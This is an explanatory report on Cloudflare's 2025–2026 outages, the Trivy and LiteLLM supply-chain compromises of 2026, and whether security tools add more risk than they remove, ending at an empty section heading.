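Visitors began getting errors at 11:28. Cloudflare was changing the permissions on its database one part at a time, so each new feature file was good or bad depending on which part had answered the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. This is unusual for an internal fault, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected a large attack. The company's status page, which did not run on Cloudflare's network, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

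At 13:05 the engineers moved two of the affected services back to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new feature files, and at 14:30 they sent an earlier file to the whole network. Most services then recovered, and the rest had recovered by 17:06. The main failure lasted about three hours, although Cloudflare later put it at two hours and ten minutes. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, also detected errors from about 11:30 and found that they occurred when the bot management feature evaluated requests.

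*Security Leaders Respond to Cloudfare Outage* (Sutherland, 2025) reports that the outage affected ChatGPT, X and local government websites. IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) adds Spotify. The technical site BestHub also lists the AI services Claude and Perplexity, but it is a weak source because it claims that the failure affected about half of all internet traffic. People could lose access to a chatbot during the outage even if its model was running normally.

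Cloudflare's own products failed in different ways. Access, which checks people's identity before letting them into a company's internal applications, failed closed. Most new logins produced an error, and nobody whose login failed reached an application. The email filter lost one source of information about senders but kept delivering mail, with somewhat less accurate spam detection. Both outcomes were reasonable, because an unchecked login can expose a whole application, while an extra spam message does little harm.

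Turnstile, a tool that distinguishes people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare used it on the login page of its control panel, so most customers who had not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published a month later, that in both outages its security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs.

### The firewall change of 5 December

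Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage while trying to protect customers from React2Shell, a newly disclosed flaw. The flaw was in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites, and let attackers run code on a site's server. On 2 December, Cloudflare had added rules against it to its web application firewall, which checks requests for attacks. Verma (2025) reports in *Cloudflare Outage Linked to Emergency Patch for New React Vulnerability* that attackers were exploiting the flaw by 5 December.

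A firewall can inspect only as much of a request as it holds in memory. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of a request's body, while Next.js, a framework based on React, accepts 1 megabyte by default. Engineers started raising the firewall's limit to 1 megabyte in a staged rollout, then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at that moment, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends a change to every server within seconds.

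This small change broke the old proxy (Cloudflare, 2025). The engineers used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving firewall rule. The testing tool depended on a rule that ran a further set of rules, and nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before. The old proxy correctly skipped the further set, but then tried to read its results. There were none, so the code stopped with an error.

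The errors lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. They affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

The December bug did not affect the new proxy. Cloudflare attributes this to Rust, whose strict type system prevents code from using a value that may not exist without handling that possibility. This is a fair point about the December bug, but Rust does not make the new proxy safe in general. In November, Rust had also required the programmer to handle a possible failure, and the programmer had done so by making the program halt.

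Cloudflare promised more kill switches after the November outage. They are useful in an emergency, but they run rarely and take effect everywhere at once, so a company has to test them at least as carefully as the features they turn off.

### What failing open would have cost

There was a strong case for failing open in November, because only the bot module had failed. If the proxy had let requests through without a bot score, the firewall and the protection against floods of traffic would still have applied. Sites would have had no bot filtering for about three hours. This could have been costly for a shop under attack from programs testing stolen passwords, but most sites would have lost much less than they did by being offline.

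Failing closed did not keep every site protected either, because some owners bypassed Cloudflare. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told KrebsOnSecurity that several well-known sites had done so for about eight hours, longer than the outage lasted. These sites lost the firewall as well as the bot scores. Turner worried that some companies had relied on Cloudflare to block common attacks and neglected the security of their own code. Attackers could tell from public address records that a site had left Cloudflare. One company he worked with recorded far more traffic than usual and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. He did not describe a confirmed break-in, so the harm from these bypasses is unknown.

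The choice was harder in December, because the failure was in the code that applied the firewall's rules, including those against React2Shell. Failing open would have exposed every affected site that still had the flaw. Although the outage lasted only 25 minutes, that was long enough for an automated attack, and an intruder might have remained after the firewall was working again.

Cloudflare's figures for two later flaws suggest how quickly such attacks begin. In October 2026, researchers disclosed php2shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had detected thousands of attempts to exploit them in the ten hours before the announcement. The number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions, as *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives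 d'exploitation après la divulgation d'une faille* reports. These were attempts, not successful attacks, and React2Shell may have attracted fewer. Still, attackers would probably have reached many vulnerable sites during a 25-minute gap.

If the firewall had failed open in December, sites that did not use React or had already installed the fix would have been better off, since they would have lost little protection, though the owner of a vulnerable site might have preferred to be offline.

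Neither outage involved hostile input, but if an attacker could trigger an error with a particular request, a firewall that failed open would let that request through. A proxy could reduce this risk by blocking individual requests that cause errors and failing open only when ordinary requests also fail. An attacker might still find a way to make the whole module fail.

### Who should decide

The website's owner is the best person to decide between failing open and failing closed. The owner bears most of the loss in either case and knows whether the site holds medical records or restaurant menus. Cloudflare cannot easily know this or whether the site's own software is up to date.

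But Cloudflare still has to choose a default, because many customers will never change the setting. Site owners also have to decide before anything goes wrong. On 18 November most of them could not log in to change their settings, so the decision fell to whoever in the organisation could redirect the site's traffic. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber advised organisations to find out afterwards which protections their staff had turned off, for how long, and who had approved it.

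In December 2025 Cloudflare said that some services would "likely" let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. The account it published when it finished the work describes choices made by Cloudflare's product teams and does not mention such a setting. The setting would matter little for bot scores, since failing open suits nearly everyone, but customers have good reasons to choose differently for the firewall.

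### The Code Orange programme

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work and had a target date of the end of March 2026. It aimed to release configuration changes in stages, make each system fail in a planned way, and let staff and customers reach their tools during an outage. Cloudflare already released new software to its own employees first, then to free customers and then to everyone else, but a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

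Before then, the programme itself caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand when a customer asked, until engineers automated the task to make it safer. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new software was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the setting that selected them without a value. The server returned all the blocks, and the software started deleting them.

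The program withdrew about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Sites that used these addresses became unreachable. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its own timeline is an hour shorter. Cloudflare had been building a system to restore an earlier state quickly, but it was not yet in use. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work intended to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. The outage was smaller than the two in 2025, partly because the program worked through the blocks gradually.

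Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) declared the programme complete on 1 May. The programme's main product is Snapstone, a system that rolls out configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses any that cause trouble. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do. The company also set up backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 people on 7 April. New coding rules ban `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers flag violations for a person to check.

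Cloudflare also adopted an alternative to failing open or failing closed, which it calls "fail stale". A system that cannot read its new configuration keeps using the last one that worked. If Bot Management received another oversized file, it would continue with the old one, and would fail open only if the old file was missing. When a bad update is the cause, as it was in November, this usually avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed. It would not help with a bug that a visitor's request can trigger, because the old configuration would fail in the same way. Old firewall rules may also miss the newest attacks.

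These measures address the causes of both 2025 outages well, but the evidence that they work comes mainly from Cloudflare. The best test so far has been urgent firewall changes like the one in December. Cloudflare deployed its protection against php2shell to all customers by default, about nine hours before the public announcement (Cloudflare, 2026). On 20 November 2026, it announced a similar protection against ruby2shell, a flaw affecting websites built with Ruby (Cloudflare, 2026). Neither change appears to have caused an outage like those of 2025.

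Smaller faults have continued. In early September 2026, a monitoring service counted 76 Cloudflare outages across 49 components in 30 days, according to IBTimes Australia. In that tally, a brief fault in one product counts the same as a failure of the whole network, and Cloudflare denied any significant disruption at the time. On the day of the ruby2shell announcement, Cloudflare's control panel had problems in the EU. *Cloudflare* (2026), from outages.live, reports that stored pages and the network's security features were not affected.

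## The Trivy scanner and the LiteLLM gateway, March 2026

Cloudflare's programmers had not planned for a bad feature file because it came from their own systems. Software projects place similar trust in outside tools that they download automatically. In March 2026 attackers exploited this trust by altering Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, so that it stole credentials from the projects that ran it. They apparently used credentials stolen this way to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many organisations use to reach AI models.

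### Build pipelines and their secrets

When a programmer submits a change to a software project, a computer usually assembles the program, tests it, checks it for known flaws and, if it is ready for release, publishes it. Engineers call this automatic process a build pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). Many projects run theirs on services such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI.

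A pipeline needs credentials to publish a project's new version on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers download packages. It can use a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. The pipeline may also hold keys to cloud accounts and databases. Nobody is present to type in the credentials, so projects often store them in environment variables, which are named values that programs running in the pipeline can read.

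Trivy is a vulnerability scanner that checks software for problems before release. It examines file systems, container images (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run) and the configuration files that describe an organisation's servers. According to Trend Micro, thousands of software projects run it in their pipelines. Trivy has to read a project's files, but in many pipelines it could also read the token used to publish the finished product, which it didn't need.

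### Pinning a version

Pinning an outside tool in a pipeline means naming the exact version to use, so that the tool changes only when someone on the project decides to change it. Without a pin, the pipeline normally takes the newest version available when it runs. On 24 March, a pipeline pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 got the same code from PyPI as the day before, while an unpinned one could get the attackers' code.

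On GitHub, a version number is a weaker pin. GitHub stores a project's code as a series of commits, or saved states, each with a hash calculated from its contents. A version number is usually a tag, a label that the project's owners attach to one commit and can later move to another. A pipeline that specifies a tag gets whichever commit has that tag at the time. Specifying a commit's full hash gets the same code every time, because different code would have a different hash.

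### The credential that Aqua had not revoked

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's pipeline and stole a token with extensive rights, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed at least one, so the attackers kept some access.

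NVD's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the entry for the attack in the US vulnerability database, suggests how replacing credentials can fail. The team took a few days to replace them and did not revoke all the old ones at once. If a token can read a project's stored passwords, and the team changes the passwords on Monday but cancels the token on Wednesday, a thief can use the token on Tuesday to copy the new passwords. The entry describes something like this as possible but does not confirm that it happened.

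### The altered releases of 19 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs Trivy on GitHub Actions, to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. They also used an Aqua service account for automated tasks to publish a malicious version of the scanner, Trivy 0.69.4.

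The attackers moved old tags, which let them reach projects that had not updated anything. A pipeline set years earlier to use a particular version of trivy-action would still have run the malicious code that evening.

The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original commit, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. A closer look would have revealed commits dated 2021 that were based on code from March 2026. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have turned on this protection after moving the tags, which would have locked the malicious versions in place.

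The script the attackers inserted was 204 lines long. The first half collected credentials and the second half was Aqua's own scanning code, so the scan ran afterwards and produced the usual results. On GitHub's computers, the malicious half searched the memory of the program that runs the pipeline, where GitHub keeps the project's secrets. On organisations' own computers, it looked in more than 50 places for cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and similar files. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters.

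The Trivy team identified the attack at about 20:38, just under three hours after it began. Aqua says the attack was contained at that point, but also lists trivy-action as unsafe until 05:40 the next morning, about twelve hours after the attackers moved the tags. On 22 March the attackers got back in, published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its paid products. The company builds them on separate systems, from a copy of Trivy that deliberately lags behind the public one and goes through a security review.

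The malicious code carried the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Aqua considers the attribution plausible because the tools and methods also resembled the group's earlier work, though anyone could have put that name in the code.

### The attack on KICS

On 23 March, researchers at the security company Wiz identified a similar attack on KICS, a Checkmarx scanner for finding mistakes in server configuration files. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attackers used a compromised service account to change all 35 tags of the KICS GitHub action. Aqua's report mistakenly calls KICS an Aqua product, but it belongs to Checkmarx, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* states.

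Credentials stolen through Trivy may have helped the attackers reach Checkmarx's KICS, although Aqua describes the KICS attack only as a parallel compromise. LiteLLM traces its compromise to Trivy, so the attackers probably did not need KICS to reach it. The KICS and LiteLLM attacks are still connected, because LiteLLM lists traffic to a domain containing Checkmarx's name as a sign of infection with the malicious LiteLLM versions.

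### The theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a server through which an organisation sends its requests to AI models. It can store the organisation's keys to every AI provider it uses, control who has access and track the cost, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Programmers can also build it into their own software as a Python package, which had more than 95 million downloads a month in March 2026.

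LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blamed the attack on three weaknesses in its pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran a compromised one. All the steps shared one environment, which gave the scanner access to secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, stored in environment variables. They presented this as their understanding at the time, while Google's Mandiant was still helping to confirm the source of the attack.

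Fixing any one of the three weaknesses would probably have stopped the theft. The malicious code would not have run if Trivy had been pinned to a safe version. It would have found nothing it could use to publish LiteLLM if the scan had run in a separate environment, or if the publishing credentials had expired after each release.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says the scan ran on GitHub Actions, but Dholakia and Jaff say everything ran on CircleCI at the time. Their account is the better source because they ran the pipeline. If they are right, LiteLLM probably downloaded the altered scanner itself rather than using one of the altered GitHub tags.

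### Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appear to have bypassed the company's release process and uploaded the packages directly. The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its public repository, so a customer who reviewed that branch would not have detected the attack.

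In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one of the gateway's files and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program in the same installation could trigger the malicious code, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

The code collected environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other computers. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across groups of servers, and installed a backdoor that could download more programs. On a gateway, the stolen environment variables might include keys for several AI providers.

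The attackers made a mistake that exposed them, and without it they might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch noticed the problem when the package crashed inside his code editor, as The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 started a second copy of Python, which read the same startup file and started a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and published his findings.

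LiteLLM says that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital (2026) gives the time as 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. Whichever is correct, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for the malicious versions.

Some of these people had LiteLLM only because they had installed another package that depended on it. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe because the image pinned the versions of its components.

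### The products listed under CVE-2026-33634

The description of CVE-2026-33634 names Trivy and its two GitHub actions. The record's list of affected products also includes LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, but not KICS. An administrator who read only the description could miss LiteLLM. CISA added the CVE to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March, with a deadline of 9 April. *U.S. CISA adds an Aquasecurity Trivy flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) also describes it as a Trivy flaw.

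The attackers put hostile code into a Trivy release, so calling it a flaw in Trivy is somewhat misleading. A CVE number usually refers to a programming mistake that an update removes. In this case an update replaces the hostile code but does nothing about passwords the attackers have already copied. NVD therefore advises organisations that may have run a compromised version to replace every secret the affected pipeline could reach.

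### Confirmed victims and reconstructed exposure

Few victims are publicly confirmed. Aqua and LiteLLM have acknowledged that attackers published malicious versions of their software, Wiz documented the attack on KICS, and McMahon found the malicious package on his own computer. Other organisations presumably lost credentials too, but may not know it or have announced it.

The most widely quoted figures come from CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, which in August 2026 linked the campaign to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK had obtained files that the attackers captured, and it used these files to work out which organisations might be affected. SecurityWeek reports that CloudSEK warned that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure". The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) also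 stresses that the totals are not a count of victims.

According to Qualysec's *Trivy Breach Cascades Into LiteLLM, Potentially Exposing Thousands of Organizations* (2026), the figure of 434,000 refers to captured files and related records, not separate pipelines. One pipeline that runs many times a day could leave many files. LiteLLM's download numbers also suggest that the figure is not a count of pipelines infected through LiteLLM. At 95 million downloads a month, people and pipelines would download it about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, or 396,000 times in three hours, and not all of those downloads would have been of the malicious versions.

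The number of organisations is more plausible, but a company's name in a stolen file does not prove that attackers entered its network. The file could have come from a contractor or contained only an expired password. Hudson Rock, another threat intelligence company, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the same attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. This is close to CloudSEK's total, but the two companies may have studied much of the same material, so their figures may not be independent.

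### The scanner's access to secrets

Trivy worked as its makers intended until 19 March. The attackers needed only a way to change the program, because it already ran in other people's pipelines. They did not need a parser bug like those Ormandy found in antivirus products. The altered GitHub actions still scanned correctly, so testing how well they detected vulnerabilities would not have revealed the theft.

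Kiran Raj, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told ITPro that TeamPCP had deliberately chosen tools related to security because they tend to run where valuable credentials are stored. One simple remedy, based on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, is to run a scanner in an environment that contains the files it has to check but no publishing credentials. An altered scanner could still steal private source code or report a dangerous program as safe, but it could not publish a new version of the product.

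LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline along these lines after the March attack. It separated unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, and began replacing its stored publishing credentials with temporary ones. It also started pinning its tools and planned to wait before adopting new versions, which gives others time to discover an attack, as McMahon did within hours.

Delaying updates can cause problems too. After the March attack, FutureSearch's staff made a habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. Later that year, this habit contributed to a billing failure, because the company installed an older version even though the fix had been available for three weeks (FutureSearch, 2026). A pinned version can also contain a known vulnerability. Pinning is still sensible for tools that run near credentials, provided that someone regularly reviews the pins and can make an exception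 for an urgent fix.

### LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. This time no security scanner was involved. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported the company's first theory, that the attacker had taken access tokens from the logs of an exposed server, perhaps through a recently patched flaw. Two days later the company published a corrected account.

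On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository, exposing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account, with full rights over all its code. From there the attacker obtained similar tokens for two engineers.

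After the March attack, LiteLLM allowed releases only from an account tied to one laptop in its office. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had relaxed this rule at the start of that week to let two engineers deliver daily bug fixes. Any two engineers could then approve a release together. The attacker had tokens for two engineers, and used one token to start the release and the other to approve it.

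The malicious version was on PyPI for a little under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. This time the attack also reached LiteLLM's public Docker images. The malicious code again ran whenever Python started and tried to read the gateway's database of keys to AI providers. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI models at the victim's expense.

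The October attack had a different cause from the one in March, but both depended on credentials that a team knew were at risk and had failed to revoke. Aqua's remaining credentials gave the attackers another chance less than three weeks after disclosure, and LiteLLM's master key still worked more than four months after the leak. After listing the exposed credentials, someone has to try each one to confirm that it no longer works.

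LiteLLM had also started signing its Docker images after March so that customers could check where they came from. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its pipeline built, signed and published the malicious release. The signature was valid because the attacker controlled the pipeline, much as CrowdStrike's faulty channel file passed its hash check because it came from CrowdStrike. In November LiteLLM switched to a signing method without a stored key, so attackers have no signing key to steal. Someone who controls the pipeline could presumably still sign a release.

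Checking the source of the code might have caught the October release. The Docker image's build records listed the repository as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real one is BerriAI/litellm. A program could compare the two names before publication and block the release if they differed, unless the attacker could disable that check too.

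## Whether security tools remove more risk than they add

The altered Trivy scanner stole credentials in March 2026, but in earlier years Trivy had presumably helped many of the same projects fix flaws before an attacker found them. Nobody can list the break-ins this prevented. Researchers and journalists write much more about security tools' failures than their successes, so a collection of failures shows how the tools can do harm, but not whether they do more harm than good.

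### Counting prevented attacks

To measure a security tool's net effect, a researcher would have to compare similar computers with and without it and count all the harm in both groups. That harm includes ordinary infections, break-ins through the tool, and outages the tool causes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 computers without antivirus software. In a year, 50 of them catch malware, and the company loses five working days to each infection. With an antivirus product, only 10 catch malware, which saves 40 × 5 = 200 days. But an attacker breaks into one computer a year through the product, and the company loses 20 days. Once in ten years, a faulty update also stops all 1,000 computers for a day, an average loss of 100 days a year. The company saves 200 days a year and loses 120, so it is 80 days better off with the product.

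If only 20 computers would have been infected without the product, and it stopped the same four-fifths of infections, it would prevent 80 lost days but still cause 120. The same product can therefore help one company and harm another. A study that ended before the faulty update would also have missed most of the days lost because of the product.

### Code size as a measure of risk

The best-known argument that security software adds risk comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2010 it hired Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, to run its computer security research, according to *Analytic Framework For Cyber Security* (2011), ShmooCon's summary of a conference talk. DARPA then compared the size of security products with that of the malware they were meant to stop.

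In *Statement by Dr. Regina E. Dugan* (2011), the agency's director told Congress that security packages had grown over 20 years from thousands of lines of code to nearly 10 million. The length of malware had hardly changed over the same period, averaging 125 lines across about 9,000 samples.

David Wagner's rule of thumb implies that a software package of 10 million lines would contain 10,000 to 50,000 defects. That is a good reason to expect exploitable flaws in large security products, but it does not show how often attackers use those flaws or how many attacks the products prevent.

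The comparison is also uneven. The chart in a later set of DARPA slides, *Cyber Defense* (2013), runs from early firewalls to "unified threat management" systems, which combine several kinds of protection in one product. Some of the growth in code therefore comes from these added functions.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called the malware figure "completely bogus" in *Some quick notes on the CNAS report* (2011). He argued that malware is harder to write than almost any other software because it has to work on nearly any computer or network, including those with security products that try to stop it, and this takes a lot of testing. Short attacks can do great damage, as the Witty worm did, but the length of an attack is a poor measure of the effort behind it because it leaves out the testing and the search for a flaw.

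DARPA had an interest in the comparison, because Dugan presented it while asking Congress to double the agency's budget for such research to more than $250 million. She still called existing defences necessary and did not suggest that anyone remove their security tools. She compared these defences to treading water, which keeps a swimmer alive but is not enough in the long run.

Zatko also pointed out that the number of viruses kept rising even as the US government spent more on security, according to VentureBeat's *Why security vendors can't keep up with malware authors*. Losses might have risen faster without that spending, so the trend does not show that the money was wasted.

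### Weakened web connections

The evidence of added risk is better for products that inspect encrypted web traffic. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks the bank's certificate to confirm that the site is genuine, and the two then encrypt their messages using a protocol called TLS. To scan these messages, a company's network appliance has to get between the browser and the bank, and some antivirus programs do the same.

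The product gives the browser a certificate it made itself, decrypts the traffic, and opens a second encrypted connection to the bank. The browser accepts the false certificate because the product's installer, or the company's administrator, has set the computer to trust certificates from that product. The browser can no longer check the bank's real certificate or choose how to encrypt the second connection, so the user's safety depends on how well the product does both.

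Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way for websites to detect interception. A browser begins each TLS connection by sending a list of the encryption methods and options it supports, and its contents and order differ between browsers. The browser also gives its name when it requests a page. If a connection supposedly comes from Chrome but the list includes an option that Chrome has never supported, some other program must have made the connection. One such option, called heartbeat, appeared in 82% of the intercepted connections, although none of the four main browsers had ever supported it.

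The researchers applied this method to 7.75 billion connections at three places. They graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared that grade with the one the user's browser would have earned on its own. The last three columns of the table give shares of the intercepted connections. "Severely broken" means that an attacker between the user and the website could decrypt the traffic.

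| Place | Intercepted | Less secure | Severely broken | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US users | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the share of connections that became less secure (97%, 32% and 54%), but its detailed results support the figures in the table. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that interception weakened about 1.6% to 4.9% of all connections.

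This comparison is fair because it measures each connection against the browser that the same person was using. It is less clear how much of the harm came from security products, since nearly half of the interception of Firefox updates came from one or more unidentified apps on Android phones. The data from the shopping sites is more useful. Of the interceptions there whose source could be identified, 58% came from antivirus programs and 35% from corporate appliances. Connections that passed through appliances did much worse than the rest, with 58.1% severely broken.

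Laboratory tests in early 2016 found that, with default settings, 11 of 12 corporate appliances and 18 of 20 antivirus and similar products made connections less secure, and 15 of the 32 introduced severe weaknesses. Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway did not check certificates at all, so an attacker who could redirect its traffic could have posed as any bank. The three products that did not weaken connections had copied the browser's own encryption methods.

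But an attacker can exploit a weakened connection only if they can intercept its traffic. Durumeric and colleagues did not count attacks on these connections, or the malware that the products caught by reading them, so their results cannot show whether the products' interception did more harm than good. The measurements are also about ten years old. Several of the researchers worked for Google, Mozilla or Cloudflare, which have an interest in keeping other companies' products out of web connections, although a vendor could easily have repeated the laboratory tests.

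"The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception" advised antivirus companies to reconsider intercepting HTTPS connections, because a program on the user's computer can already read files and the browser's memory. This is good advice because it would remove a known risk and probably sacrifice little protection. Windows Defender, Norton and McAfee did not intercept connections in the paper's tests, so an antivirus product can evidently do without it. A network appliance doesn't have this alternative, because it can see only the traffic.

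### How much the tools catch

A tool that catches very little is hard to justify even if it adds only a small risk. Yao, Li and colleagues (2020) studied 100 Android security apps in *Security Apps under the Looking Glass* and tested 86 of them on a phone with six known pieces of malware installed. Only 32 apps detected all six, while 30 detected none.

The apps also requested extensive access to the phone, with an average of 22 permissions each, including about four that Android classes as dangerous, such as reading stored files. According to their privacy policies, about a fifth might resell the data they collected. Clean Master had more than a billion downloads and an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 before Google removed it on suspicion of advertising fraud. User ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether a security app should have such access.

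These results describe the available apps better than they describe the protection most people have. The researchers chose 60 of the 100 apps at random from the less popular ones, and some of the apps did not claim to scan for malware. Norton, McAfee and Kaspersky detected all six samples. The study is therefore a strong reason to avoid obscure security apps, but not well-known ones.

DARPA's slides describe a more demanding test, on a fully patched military computer with the Defense Department's standard security software. Two people spent three days and $18,000 on the test. They found two ways to break in remotely and more than 25 ways to gain further rights, and the security software did not detect them. This shows that capable attackers could bypass the software, but not that it made the computer easier to attack, because the slides do not trace any of the weaknesses to the software.

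Most people are more likely to encounter common malware than to face a team like this. In a field trial described in a survey by Pendleton and colleagues, Lévesque and colleagues monitored the laptops of 50 people for four months. All 50 had antivirus software, and 19 of them (38%) encountered malware. Pendleton and colleagues count this as evidence in favor of the software, reasoning that the 19 laptops would have been infected without it.

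That probably overstates the benefit. Users might never have opened some of the files, and the browser or Windows might have blocked others. The trial had no group without antivirus software to show how often this happens. With only 50 people in the trial, the true share who encounter malware could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

The benefit would still be substantial even if it were much smaller than assumed in the survey. If only a tenth of these encounters would have led to an infection, about 4% of laptops would have caught malware in four months, or 11% in a year. That is more than twice the rate in the example of the 1,000 computers, where the product was already worth having. This supports the warning in the survey, taken from Nayak and colleagues, that removing security software does not necessarily improve security.

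The trial was far too small to measure the harm that antivirus software causes. It followed 50 laptops for four months, which is equivalent to following about 17 for a year. If attackers broke into one computer in a thousand each year through its antivirus product, researchers would need about 60 such trials to expect a single case.

### Built-in protection or additional tools

Windows includes Defender, so the practical question for most people is how much a second antivirus product adds. If Defender alone prevented 40 of the 50 infections in the example, another product could prevent at most 10 more. That would save at most 50 days, while the product's own flaws and outages would still cause 120 lost days.

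The best argument for relying on built-in protection is that an additional product brings another set of parsers, another privileged service and another company that can send a faulty update to every machine. According to Yao and colleagues, Apple and Google both indicate that phone users who use only the official app stores and install updates do not need a separate security app. Both companies run such a store, so they have an interest in saying this.

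Built-in protection has serious flaws too, as the attacks on Defender in 2026 showed. Defender is on so many computers that malware authors have a strong reason to test their programs against it before using them. The official app stores are not completely safe either, since two of the six samples in the Android study had been in Google's store. But people had downloaded one only about fifty times and the other about a thousand, which suggests the danger to any one user was small.

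Supporters of layered protection argue that one tool can catch what another misses. If two products each miss 20% of malware, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. For example, separate companies have detected attacks on security products themselves. Huntress noticed an intruder using a flaw in Defender, and Volexity discovered the attacks on Ivanti's VPN gateway by monitoring the network behind it.

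But if both products miss the same 20%, the second adds no protection, and an attacker can still exploit a flaw in either. Products are more likely to miss the same attacks when they share code, as Sophos's antivirus and Cisco's email appliances did in 2012. A second layer is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first and needs few privileges. A monitor that only receives copies of network traffic can meet both conditions.

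On this evidence, a home user with an up-to-date computer probably gains little from a second antivirus product. An organisation has a better case for an additional endpoint tool if it has people who will act on the alerts. These are judgements from individual cases, because none of the studies compared built-in protection alone with built-in protection plus another product.

Buyers can still ask vendors better questions, like the ones DARPA put to applicants for *Cyber Fast Track* (2011), a research funding programme that Zatko managed. Applicants had to explain how their idea would increase or shrink the attack surface, what new surface it would create, and how they would defeat the idea themselves. They could admit to weaknesses but could not claim that there were none.

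### Comparing similar computers

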